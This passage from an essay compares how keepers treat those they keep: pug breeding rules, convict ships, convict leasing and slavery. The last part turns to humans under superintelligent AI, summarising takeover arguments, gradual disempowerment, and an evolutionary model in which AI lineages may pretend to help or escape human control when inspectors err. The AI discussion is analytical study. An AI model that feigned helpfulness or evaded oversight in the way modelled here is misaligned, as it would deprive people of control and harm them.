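Dutch law has prohibited breeding that harms the parents or their young since 2014, but inspectors had no clear way to apply this to short faces. In 2019 the government adopted a standard based on the ratio of muzzle length to braincase length. Breeders may not use a dog with a ratio below 0.3. As a transitional measure, they may use one between 0.3 and 0.5, but only under certain conditions. A dog at 0.5 or above meets the standard. A dog with a 12 cm braincase needs a muzzle of at least 3.6 cm to avoid the outright ban and 6 cm to meet the standard. A typical pug falls far below both limits.

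The 0.5 limit has some scientific support. Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, found BOAS only in dogs whose muzzles were less than half as long as their braincases, and the risk rose steeply as muzzles got shorter.

Breeders object that the rule excludes dogs that breathe well. They can cite *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* (Liu, Troconis and colleagues, 2017), in which external measurements of 604 pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs explained less than half of the variation in the disease. Within these breeds, measuring a dog's shape is therefore a poor substitute for the exercise test. Packer and colleagues' result applies to comparisons across many breeds, where muzzle length distinguishes dogs at risk from safe ones.

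Defenders of the rule reply that flat faces cause other harms besides poor breathing. A pug with Grade 0 breathing still has exposed eyes and folded skin. A skull measurement also doesn't depend on how hard the dog ran that day or how well the assessor heard. But the rule excludes some healthy dogs from breeds that have few to spare. It excludes nearly all pugs, so in practice a Dutch breeder who wants to meet the standard has to cross them with other dogs.

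### Crossing with other breeds

Some breeders already cross pugs with a longer-nosed breed, such as the Jack Russell terrier, to produce retropugs. One cross can lengthen the muzzle far more quickly than breeding only from pugs, whose faces are all short.

Kennel clubs have traditionally resisted outcrossing because a registered dog's parents must both belong to the breed. The Dalmatian shows what can happen when they relent. Nearly all pedigree Dalmatians carried a gene that raises uric acid and can cause bladder stones. In 1973 an American breeder crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer and then mated the descendants back to Dalmatians, keeping those with the pointer's normal gene. After *k* such matings, the average share of pointer ancestry is

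(1/2)^(k+1),

or less than 1% after six. The dogs looked like Dalmatians and had normal uric acid.

The same method would fail for the pug if breeders used it to recover the old appearance. The Dalmatian's defect was invisible, so breeders could remove it and keep the spots. When pug crosses are mated back to pugs, each mating that shortens the face also brings back the cause of the disease. Outcrossing can help only if breeders and buyers accept a permanent change in the dog's appearance.

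Crossbreeding doesn't guarantee health in other respects. McMillan and colleagues found a median lifespan of 12.0 years for crossbred dogs and 12.7 for purebred ones, and they note that any advantage in the first generation of a cross may fade in later ones. Their crossbreds ranged from planned crosses to dogs of unknown ancestry, so the comparison is weak evidence about a careful programme with health tests.

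### The Norwegian court cases

An animal protection society in Norway sued the national kennel club, breed clubs and several breeders, arguing that breeding bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels broke the Animal Welfare Act, which forbids breeding that harms animals' physical or mental functions. The Oslo district court agreed about both breeds in January 2022. In November the appeal court cleared the bulldog breeders but upheld the ruling on Cavaliers, as did the Supreme Court in 2023.

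The dog with the flatter face did better in court because breeders can hardly avoid the Cavalier's main health problems by choosing different Cavaliers. Inherited heart disease and a disorder in which fluid-filled cavities form in the spinal cord are both too widespread in the breed. The ruling left room for crossing Cavaliers with other breeds in a serious, scientifically planned programme. The decisive issue was therefore whether the breeders had a realistic way to produce healthy puppies from the dogs they had, which is a harder test than showing that some dogs of the breed are well.

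### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Kennel clubs argue that bans mostly affect careful breeders, who register their dogs and test their health, and drive buyers to puppy farms and illegal imports. This is a serious worry, because only about 20% of French bulldogs entering the Danish registry have a kennel club pedigree, and the rest are already outside the club's breeding rules. But the clubs' own health schemes miss those dogs too, which is a reason not to leave the problem to the clubs. A law can at least apply to every breeder, and a ban on acquiring a type of animal, like the Dutch one on folded-ear cats, also removes the reason to import it.

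Owners sometimes object that their dog enjoys its life and would never have been born under such a rule. This may well be true of many pugs. But a household that couldn't buy a pug would probably get some other dog, which would also enjoy being loved and could breathe easily while it played.

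## People kept for another's profit: slavery, leased convicts and convict ships

People have also kept other people for profit. Most of the six questions apply unchanged, including who bears the loss when someone dies and whether an outsider enforces a minimum standard of care. But kept people understand their position and can complain, escape or revolt, so a keeper may spend money on controlling them instead of caring for them.

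### Paid for every convict taken aboard

Between 1788 and 1868 Britain landed about 158,700 convicts in Australia, mostly from merchant ships under government contract. It had earlier sent convicts to its American colonies. According to *The Convict Ships* (Bateson, 1959), contractors there could sell each convict's labour for the length of the sentence, so they profited from landing convicts in good health. In Australia, contractors had to hand the convicts over to the governor and could not sell their labour.

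The three ships of the Second Fleet sailed in January 1790. The contractors, the London shipping firm Camden, Calvert & King, received £17 7s. 6d. for each convict who came aboard, and had to feed and clothe them out of that sum.

| Ship | Convicts embarked | Deaths on the voyage | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 502 | 158 | 31% |
| Scarborough | 259 | 73 | 28% |
| Surprize | 256 | 36 | 14% |
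| Total | 1,017 | 267 | 26% |

Sturgess (2025), in *Australia's Death Fleet*, counts over 400 deaths, about 40% of the convicts, by including those before the ships sailed and in the four months after they arrived.

The Lady Juliana, which had left with female convicts six months earlier, had a different contract. Its contractor received a monthly rate for the ship and sixpence a day to feed each convict, according to Sturgess (2024) in *Two Ships Too Many*, so he lost little when the ship stopped for fresh food. Sturgess reports that only one convict died, but elsewhere gives the ship's mortality as 2.7%. Women generally survived these voyages better than men, so the fairest comparison is with the women on the Neptune, where 11 of 78 (14%) died.

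If food cost sixpence (a fortieth of a pound) per convict per day, the Second Fleet's contractors saved £4, almost a quarter of their flat fee per convict, when a convict died at the start of the 160-day voyage. The flat fee also gave them a reason to hurry, because a thousand convicts ate about £25 worth of food a day, in port or at sea. The owners expected the Neptune to sail to New South Wales without stopping. The naval agent on board made the ship stop at the Cape of Good Hope because of scurvy, but it left after little more than two weeks, before the convicts had fully recovered.

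### Was the contract to blame?

Bateson blames the captains of the Neptune and the Surprize, who he believes deliberately starved the convicts. He also thinks the captains of all three ships kept the convicts below deck too much.

Sturgess disputes much of this after examining statements by 31 of the Neptune's crew. A lawyer who was prosecuting the captain and suing him for the crew's wages had written or rewritten large parts of the statements. He also forged a letter from a convict who never existed. Sturgess accepts that the steward cheated the convicts with light weights and that the captain and first mate beat people, but he attributes most of the deaths to typhus. The convicts had brought it from a prison hulk at Plymouth, and nobody on board could cure it.

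Sturgess argues that brutality can't explain the deaths, citing the record of the Scarborough's captain, John Marshall, who had a good reputation. Marshall lost less than 1% of his convicts when he took the same ship out with the First Fleet in 1787, and 28% in 1790. His character is therefore an unlikely cause, but the contract could still be one. The government had paid for the First Fleet by the ton and the month, and both the payment terms and the convicts' health had changed between his two voyages.

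Money may also have affected how the government dealt with typhus. When the disease broke out among soldiers due to sail for New South Wales on HMS Gorgon, the government delayed the ship, moved the sick to a hulk and destroyed their bedding. But it let the Second Fleet sail, and Sturgess suggests this was possibly because it would have owed the contractors for any delay. The colony needed the soldiers, while Bateson says officials at home cared more about emptying the gaols than about the convicts' health.

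### Paying for convicts who arrived alive

After the Second Fleet, the government began making part of the payment depend on the convicts' survival. A 1792 contract for Irish convicts paid £17 for each one who embarked and another £5 for each who landed in satisfactory health. Feeding a convict for the whole voyage cost about £4, so the contractor now lost money if one died. Sturgess (2026) reports in *John Hunter* that less than 1% of the convicts died on the Boddington, which sailed for the same contractor in 1793.

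Captain Hill, an army officer who sailed with the Second Fleet, called the slave trade merciful by comparison, because a slave ship's master gained by keeping his captives alive. But traders shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic, and about 1.8 million of them died on the way. The British Parliament didn't rely on the traders' interest in keeping captives alive. Dolben's Act of 1788 required a bonus of £100 for the master and £50 for the surgeon if less than 2% of the captives died, and half as much if no more than 3% died. From about 1795 the government also regularly paid bonuses to masters and surgeons on convict ships.

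A payment for survivors can't do much if the person who receives it doesn't control the main danger. The Hillsborough sailed in December 1798 under a contract that paid £18 for each convict embarked and £4 10s. 6d. for each one landed. Typhus was raging in the hulks that supplied some of the convicts. Sir Jeremiah Fitzpatrick, the surgeon who inspected the ship, objected to taking convicts from those hulks and sent some of the sick back. The Home Office told him not to do so again without the Home Secretary's approval. Of the 300 convicts who sailed, 95 died. The contractor lost about £430 out of a possible £6,760, or 6%, and the officials who had supplied the sick men lost nothing.

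Historians disagree about which reform did most to reduce deaths on convict ships. Bateson credits the naval surgeons who took charge of the convicts' health on each ship from about 1815. *Convict Transportation to New South Wales, 1787–1849* (Sturgess, Rahman and Argyrous, 2018) finds a larger fall in deaths in 1800, after officials began to supervise the ships' own surgeons more closely. Fitzpatrick had given these surgeons written directions and improved the ventilation, and from 1798 they had to keep journals.

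Excluding three ships with exceptionally high mortality, 8.2% of convicts died in 1796–1800, 3.1% in the next five years and 0.8% once naval surgeons took charge. Both sides have a case, because the first fall saved more lives per thousand convicts but the second was proportionally larger, at 74% compared with 62%.

Payment probably helped, but it can't explain the timing by itself, because bonuses were already common in the years when 8.2% died. The government also changed several things at once. Botany Bay Men's *Transportation Contracts* (2024) notes that the Victualling Board, which supplied the navy's food, took over the convicts' provisions in 1797. After that, contractors had less to gain from underfeeding convicts or from their early deaths.

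### Complaints and mutinies

Unlike crowded hens, convicts could report being cheated, but this didn't always help them. On the Queen, which sailed in 1791, the second mate issued 60 pounds of beef when he should have issued 132. The naval agent had the convicts elect one of their own to watch the mate, but the mate let this convict take as much food as he liked, and the convict kept quiet. Magistrates in Sydney confirmed the fraud. The British government prosecuted nobody, and Bateson thinks it feared that a trial would discredit the whole system of transportation.

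The captains also had reason to fear the convicts. Sturgess counts 13 ships that carried men to New South Wales between 1793 and 1800. Prisoners rose violently on two of them and conspired on another six. A captain could reduce the danger by keeping the men below in irons, but this made it harder to keep them and their quarters clean, and disease spread. Bateson attributes the high death rate on the Scarborough directly to the close confinement that followed a reported plot.

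The Royal Admiral (1792) carried George Thompson, who had supervised prisoners on a hulk. He had the convicts choose an inspector from among themselves, and he persuaded the officers that an informer had made up a conspiracy. The crew removed most of the men's irons before the ship left English waters. The convicts did not mutiny, but almost 10% of them died on the voyage or within three months of landing.

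### Convicts leased to employers

After the Civil War, Southern states needed money and employers wanted cheap labour. *One Dies, Get Another* (Mancini, 1996) describes how the states met both needs by leasing out their prisoners. The employer, or lessee, paid the state rent, fed and disciplined the convicts for a fixed number of years, and could put them to any kind of work.

A lessee had paid nothing to acquire the convicts, so he lost no capital when one died. Like someone who rents a donkey, he could gain by overworking a man as long as the state sent another, whereas a slaveholder who did so risked losing what he had paid for the man. Mancini's title comes from a Southern delegate to an 1883 conference on charities and prisons. The delegate said that owners could afford to look after a good slave, but that nobody owned the convicts, so if one died you got another.

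Death rates were very high in some states. In Mississippi in 1882, 126 of 735 black convicts died, or 17%, compared with two of 83 white convicts. In Alabama about four in ten convicts died in 1870. In Northern prisons, which generally kept convicts inside the walls, 1 or 2% commonly died each year.

The comparison isn't exact, because Southern prisoners faced more malaria and may have been in worse health when they arrived. But the official figures may leave out some deaths. A review of *One Dies, Get Another* reports that mines and plantations commonly had secret graveyards for convicts whom overseers had beaten or tortured to death. It also says that Mississippi was known for death rates as high as those in an epidemic, even when there wasn't one.

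The state could have stopped this by charging the lessee for each death or by inspecting the camps. But the state was also a keeper, since it collected the rent and saved the cost of building prisons. It even helped keep replacements cheap. *Convict Leasing in the South*, from Who Built America?, describes how, after the war, Southern states passed laws that restricted black people's freedom and gave them harsh sentences for petty theft and vagrancy, which greatly increased the number of convicts.

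The states could also keep a convict for longer. Ida B. Wells, a journalist who campaigned against lynching, retold one such case in an 1893 essay, reprinted as Abolition Notes' *The Convict Lease System*. A court sentenced a young black woman to six months on a Mississippi convict farm for fighting, and court costs and other charges extended this to 18 months. When she failed to do a full day's work, her keepers tied her up by the thumbs, which made her give birth prematurely, and the baby died. She and other women testified that the guards and the cook forced them to have sex to get food.

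### The argument that owners protect their property

Defenders of American slavery argued that an owner had every reason to look after his slaves because they were valuable property. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, claimed that slaves were better off than free workers, whose employers could dismiss them when they were sick or old.

The argument had some truth to it. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who travelled through the South in the 1850s, met a Virginia planter who had hired Irish labourers to drain a field. The planter lost nothing if one of them died, but he said a slave's life was too valuable to risk on such dangerous work.

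An owner's interest in keeping enslaved people alive also depended on the price of replacing them. While slave ships kept bringing new captives to the British Caribbean, many sugar planters considered it cheaper to buy adults than to raise children. After Britain banned the trade in 1807, planters had more reason to keep mothers and babies alive. Some offered mothers rewards, but in most of the colonies deaths continued to exceed births until slavery ended in the 1830s. Although children were now worth more to them, planters didn't cut back enough on the work that exhausted the women.

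### Well-fed workers and hungry children

The best evidence on how American slaveholders fed enslaved people comes from the heights of the enslaved. Ships that carried them along the American coast recorded how tall they were. *A Peculiar Population* (Steckel, 1986) used heights and death records to compare enslaved people of different ages. It found that children were very poorly nourished but workers were remarkably well fed. The children were very short, then caught up to an unusual extent after they started work.

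Owners gained from this difference. Suppose better food costs $10 a year for a child's first ten years and raises the chance of living to ten from 50% to 60%. If a ten-year-old sells for $400, the better food earns the owner an average of $40 per child but costs at least $60, because six children in ten live to eat all of it. Spending the same $10 on an adult earns a profit within a year if the extra food lets him pick $15 more cotton. Later research on slaves' heights concluded that underfeeding children until they could work was profitable even though more of them died.

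Owners neglected slave children even before birth. *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* puts slaves' average birth weight at about 5.1 pounds. According to the history site Brewminate, owners gave pregnant women no extra rations and kept them at heavy field work until the last week, and slave infants and children died at twice the rate of white children in the South. A healthy baby would have been worth more to the owner, but only years later, whereas the mother's work brought in money at once.

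Heights reflect disease and hard work as well as food, so the short children don't prove that owners calculated each ration. But in later work Steckel found that owners changed how well slaves were nourished when there were sustained shifts in prices. This is what one would expect if owners fed people according to what the food would earn.

### Whipping and sale

The property argument also overlooks that an owner could gain from hurting a valuable worker if the others learned of it and worked harder. The diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter, records about 160 whippings in a little under two years. In the 1970s two economic historians calculated from this that each hand received an average of 0.7 whippings a year, which makes them sound rare. Their critics pointed out that someone was whipped every four or five days, and that the others would have seen or heard about it.

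A high price gave an owner a reason to keep an enslaved person alive, but also a reason to sell them. As cotton growing spread west, buyers there paid more for workers than planters in Virginia or Maryland could earn by keeping them. Historians estimate that sales broke up roughly a fifth to a third of slave marriages in the states that sold people to the cotton frontier. Buyers paid for a person's ability to work and bear children, and separating a woman from her husband did not lower her price.

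McInerney's curve leaves out this kind of loss. A cow may suffer when a farmer takes her calf, but she has no plans for the calf's future. Human flourishing includes having a say over one's own life, and even a considerate owner who fed a slave well could take away whatever say the slave had.

### Why owners feared reading

Some improvements in a person's life make the person harder to control. The rule for when a keeper stops improving conditions therefore needs another term. Let L be what the keeper expects to lose through escape, revolt or refusal to work, and L′ the change that a small further improvement makes to it. The keeper stops where

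R′ + V′ = C′ + L′.

L′ is probably close to zero for food, but it could be large for reading and writing, because a slave who could write could forge a travel pass or send messages to people on other plantations. An owner might therefore forbid lessons even if they were free and would have made a worker more productive. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, recalled that his master in Baltimore stopped his own wife from teaching Douglass to read, saying it would make him unfit to be a slave.

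An owner who let a slave learn to read also put his neighbours at risk, so slaveholders acted together. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read or write, and many tightened their laws after Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831. They also restricted meetings and sent out patrols to check passes. These rules stopped an owner from treating people better even if he wanted to, whereas in the animal cases an outside rule usually made keepers treat animals better than their own interest required.

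For other improvements, L′ is negative, so a keeper gains more from them than the extra work alone. Thompson's fairness on the Royal Admiral made the convicts easier to manage. Some slaveholders encouraged marriage partly because a man with a wife and children was less likely to run away. Marriage also let the owner threaten to punish the man by selling his family.

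## Humans under AI as workers, sources of data and repairers

On the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans could survive alongside a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that usefulness would not keep humans alive, because the AI could put the matter and energy in people to better use.

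On this view, a person has to earn the AI more than any other use of the same resources would, just as each hen in Lusk and Norwood's barn had to earn more than another hen would in her space. But the hens that met this condition had only 28% of their peak wellbeing. The AI might keep people alive because they are useful, yet gain nothing from their flourishing.

### Trading with ants

Some people who doubt that AI would trade with humans point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this misunderstands ants, which could clean the inside of pipes, chase other insects off crops or mend small cracks, and can't be forced to do this work. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace raises their pay to $5 to draw them away from foraging. She estimates that they could clear the crumbs from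 the floor of a small cafeteria for this amount, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

She argues that the trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what they want or hold them to an agreement. An AI could do both with people. Even a creature without useful skills can trade its cooperation if it understands an offer. For example, a colony that left a house in return for a plate of honey would save the homeowner the trouble of killing it.

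Grace's argument is a good answer to the claim that a large gap in power rules out trade, but it doesn't settle what the terms of trade would be. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and this made forced labour more profitable without giving the workers a share. Someone who could talk to ants might offer them honey or threaten them with poison, depending on which cost less. Grace also accepts that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

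### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists have a reason to expect people and AI to trade even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 100 reports or make ten deliveries, and a person can write one report or make one delivery. Each delivery means ten fewer reports from the robot, but only one fewer from the person. If the robot's operator pays the person the value of five reports for each delivery, both gain. The person has a comparative advantage in deliveries despite being ten times slower at them.

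The comparative advantage argument proves that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but the stronger side may do better still by taking the other's land. The argument also sets no lower limit on wages. The operator won't pay a person more for a delivery than it would cost to use the robot. If the robot makes ten deliveries an hour and an hour of its time costs $100, the limit is $10 per delivery, so a person who makes eight deliveries in an eight-hour day can earn up to $80. If robot time falls to $10 an hour, the same person can earn at most $8. If food and housing cost $40 a day, no one can live on that wage, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

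Robot labour is likely to get cheaper as companies build more robots. Meanwhile, people's cost of living could rise if demand from data centres and power plants pushes up the price of land and energy. Farm horses were in a similar position, because they ate as much after tractors arrived as before.

Rising pay is weak evidence that people will stay useful, because wages may rise before they fall. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that employ both people and AI. As AI improves, firms grow, which at first makes the people who coordinate them more valuable, but further progress makes these coordinators less valuable. If the composition of firms stayed fixed, coordinators' wages would fall the whole time. In some cases firms replace people gradually, while in others firms staffed only by people survive until machine production becomes cheaper and then disappear all at once.

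### What AI agents hire people for

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, already hire people for some work in the physical world. In February 2026 two founders launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can find people and pay them in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans to do the real-world* describes the site as probably a joke, but one that points to a real limit of AI. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, lists tasks such as making deliveries, having a panic attack, describing how food tastes, walking dogs and checking things in person.

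At the start, the site had far more workers than work. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports about 70 agents and a claimed 70,000 registered people, although researchers found only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied to collect a parcel for $40, but the job remained undone. A reporter spent two days looking for work and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single* (2026). The company's profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, describes more substantial projects, including data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat. In the profile, the company, which has a commercial interest in the claim, also predicts that AI will create more work for humans.

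We can apply the six questions to a real case, though one small website can't show how much work AI systems will need from people. An agent there pays per finished task, so 30 applicants cost it no more than one, and those it doesn't choose have wasted their time. If a courier gets hurt, the courier bears the loss and the agent hires someone else. Replacing a courier costs the agent almost nothing, just as replacing a leased convict cost an employer almost nothing. The agent can check whether the parcel arrived but not how tired the courier is. A rested courier may be more reliable, but that can't be worth much on a $40 errand.

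Decoupling may already have begun, since the data that people collect for robotics companies could help build robots that do the same errands. These workers' best protection comes from outside the arrangement, through employment law and the courts, which can still hold the person or company behind each agent responsible. Workers can also refuse a job, which leased convicts couldn't, though refusing is harder for someone with no other income.

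People with rare skills would be in a stronger position. If an AI relied on a few hundred engineers who each needed ten years of training, it would gain by protecting their health and concentration, as a guide dog school does with its dogs. It would have no such reason to look after retired engineers or anyone else.

### People as sources of data

AI companies train their models largely on text that people wrote, and they pay people to write and grade answers. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers may use up most of the good public text between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continue. Epoch presents this as a projection that depends on the scenario. The paper also cites research in *Nature* on "model collapse", in which models trained indiscriminately on other models' output get worse because rare kinds of text gradually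 disappear.

This suggests that AI systems will keep needing people, but the need may be smaller than it looks. Later experiments avoided collapse by adding model output to the human text instead of replacing that text. A company can also keep training on existing text whatever happens to its writers, whereas a dairy farmer has to keep a cow alive to get more milk.

New data requires some living people, because language, events and tastes change, but not very many. To estimate what share of people prefer one answer to another, to within one percentage point at the usual 95% confidence, a company needs about 9,600 randomly chosen people, and that number is almost the same for a population of one million as for eight billion. Covering rare languages and occupations would add to the total, but a keeper interested only in data could manage with a sample of humanity.

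Whether those people need to flourish depends on what data the keeper collects. Doctors who check medical answers need an education and enough sleep to concentrate. Someone choosing the better of two jokes only needs to respond honestly. For some data, more wellbeing could lower the keeper's payoff. A dairy farmer gains nothing from mastitis, but a company that wants recordings of panic attacks, one of the tasks on Becher's list, needs people who are panicking.

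Buyers can test answers for accuracy and consistency, but a miserable person's answers may pass, just as a lame cow's milk is as good as any other. A worker who burns out from reading violent material all day bears most of the loss as long as replacements are easy to find. AI companies can also rely less on people by training a second model to predict human ratings and using its predictions in place of new ratings. They still need people to check the model from time to time, and more often if tastes change quickly.

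### How repairers could make helpfulness pay

People might have more influence if AI systems needed them for repairs and people could choose which systems to repair. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) start from Butler's claim that machines would be kind because they depended on man, and work out when this would be true.

They treat AI systems as an evolving population. Each running copy earns resources that are used to run more copies, and copies with the same inherited tendencies form a lineage, such as a family of models. Lineages that multiply faster become more common, whether or not any AI intends this.

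In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy of an AI system either spends part of its resources on helping people or spends everything on multiplying. Helping slows the growth of that copy's lineage. It may also make people healthier and better able to maintain AI systems, but this benefits every lineage, including those that did nothing for people. Dependence on humans therefore doesn't by itself favour helpfulness.

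The advantage comes from failures that hit every copy in a lineage at once, which can happen because the copies may share weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run on the same infrastructure. If people then restore only the copies that helped them, a lineage of 1,000 copies that never help anyone disappears at the first such failure. If 200 of the copies use 10% of their resources to help people, the lineage produces 2% fewer new copies in an ordinary cycle, but it has 200 left to start again with after a failure. It grows faster in the long run because those copies are restored.

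Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle and *c* the share of its resources that a copy spends on helping. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they choose. Let *a* be the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it. If people are right more than half the time and offer no other rewards, evolution favours a helpful share of

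*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative and one if it is above one. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these shares:

| Accuracy of restoration | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
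| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears if accuracy is 85.5% or lower, even when the AI can't repair itself at all. It also disappears once self-repair reaches 20.4% of human capacity, even when people choose perfectly. At that point, people could still repair the lineage almost five times as well as it could repair itself, but evolution would no longer favour helping them. In this example, kindness ends much earlier than Butler expected. He thought it would last until the machines could reproduce by themselves.

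People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary cycles, for instance with computing power or money. If the rewards make up for what copies lose by helping, evolution favours lineages that always help. If people can tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones with 90% accuracy, a reward would have to be at least 12.5% of a copy's normal earnings to make up for a 10% loss, because unhelpful copies also collect some of the rewards.

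### How this protection can fail

Decoupling can be abrupt in the model. A lineage can invest in repairing itself instead of helping people, and evolution favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. A technical advance that makes self-repair a slightly better investment than helping people can therefore reduce helpfulness to zero at once.

Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of technicians looks after more copies, each copy gets less human help. A lineage whose self-repair is worth 5% of human help today would pass the 20.4% threshold once the AI population had grown a little more than fourfold. The loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without people. Human help isn't diluted in this way when a single software patch repairs every copy.

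Somebody also has to find out which copies were helpful. This takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao find that careful choosing dies out if everyone shares its benefits equally. It can survive if those who choose carefully get something extra, but only when enough people do it. In the example, helpfulness disappears unless more than 71% of people choose perfectly, assuming the rest choose at random.

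This is the least convincing result, because the model treats careful choosing as an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over generations. A government can pay inspectors out of taxes, as Britain paid naval surgeons on the convict ships. But inspectors could restore the systems that treated them well and ignore how those systems treated everyone else.

People can also punish unhelpful systems by limiting their use. Harsher punishment isn't always better, because inspectors make mistakes. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, pretending to help uses 15% and escaping human control uses 20%. If inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, honest help is the most successful strategy only when the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's offspring. Ignoring people works better if the penalty is smaller, and pretending works better if it is larger,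 because wrongly punished helpers then lose so much.

Even where some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to save humanity. In the model, helpful copies speed up human population growth and unhelpful ones slow it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If an unhelpful copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity would have to be helpful to avoid net harm to the human population. In the example, at most 20% is. If the AI population could also outgrow the human one without human help, people would eventually die out, even though AI systems would still do some things for them.

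The outcome is different if AI can't repair itself at all and its effect on human population growth has a limit. With fewer people left to make repairs, further failures would shrink the AI population and relieve the pressure on humans. AI's dependence on people would then prevent human extinction, but the human population might still collapse repeatedly.

### How much weight the model can bear

Nobody has measured the main quantities, especially how often shared failures occur. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair and no extra rewards. Evolution favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of them. Using more favourable ranges for all four main assumptions raised this share to 99.7%, and keeping the original ranges but adding a 20% reward raised it to 36.4%. These results suggest that ordinary rewards could matter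 more than repairs after rare disasters, though the percentages aren't probabilities of survival.

The model also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so some can help while others don't. If all the copies did the same thing in each cycle, the lineage couldn't spread its risk this way. According to Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, the example would require accuracy of about 99.4% instead of 85.5%. Helpfulness would disappear once self-repair passed 0.6% of human capacity instead of 20.4%. Copies of one model often respond alike to the same situation, so the true figures may be closer to 99.4% and 0.6%.

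The model also simplifies how AI behaviour evolves. Most of the results assume that it adjusts at once to whatever multiplies fastest, but Lo and Zhao's simulations show that this can take many human generations. The model leaves out companies' choices about which AIs to train and sell, and the possibility that an AI might anticipate the selection and plan around it. It measures only how fast the human population grows, not whether people live well.

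Repairers would also have to keep their skills. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider people who remain capable without AI, which reduces their number of offspring by some fraction but protects them when AI fails. The share of such people that evolution favours is the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by that fraction. If the chance is 6% and the reduction is 30%, only a fifth of people stay independent. More reliable AI would lower this share, leaving fewer people able to repair anything.

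### States and firms that need people

AI might also change how human institutions treat people. States need citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work, and firms need people as workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this need helps keep institutions aligned with human interests, alongside direct controls such as voting and consumer choice. As AI replaces people in more roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people. The researchers call this gradual disempowerment and think it could become irreversible even if no AI seizes power.

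The rule R′ + V′ = C′ helps to explain the economic part. Suppose a year of schooling costs a state $10,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $50,000 in today's money. A 30% tax on that gain raises $15,000, so even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for the schooling. If AI reduced the gain to $10,000, the tax would raise $3,000, and the government would pay only if it valued the child's education for another reason, such as the parents' votes.

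*Position* (2026), a paper with the same short title that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future to states that live on oil. Their governments depend little on taxing people's work, so they have less reason to look after them. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Norway also earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy with generous public services, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. The comparison therefore somewhat supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax before governments stop needing workers.

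*Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet is rarely exploited because other people don't collude against him. AI systems in China and the United States seem unlikely to collude either. Cheap copies of advanced models could also spread ownership widely, so that many people and systems keep one another in check.

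Wide ownership would protect people if it happened. The point about collusion is weaker. The laws and customs that protect a lone individual also protect millions of workers and taxpayers whom the state needs, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state may stop needing any of them. This wouldn't require collusion. American farmers replaced their horses with tractors one farm at a time, as each farmer found it profitable.

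Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' treat technology as the force that drives history and leave out people's resistance. He says these accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear a bank failure can cause it by withdrawing their money. The belief that AI will soon replace everyone could therefore provoke serious conflict long before that happens.

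In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi doubts that resistance would succeed. Countries, firms and individuals compete, so each has a reason to use AI wherever it works better. He thinks stopping them from doing so would be much harder than agreeing to pause the development of new models, which is already difficult.

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept all this passively, but their power to resist depends partly on when they act. Dock workers can cost a port money by striking only until machines can unload the ships. After that, they have to rely on votes, the courts or other people's sympathy.

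## Humans under AI as companions, owners and holders of rights

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, warned that people might never regain control once computers had taken it, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the remark from Life magazine and argues that people shouldn't want to be kept as pets.

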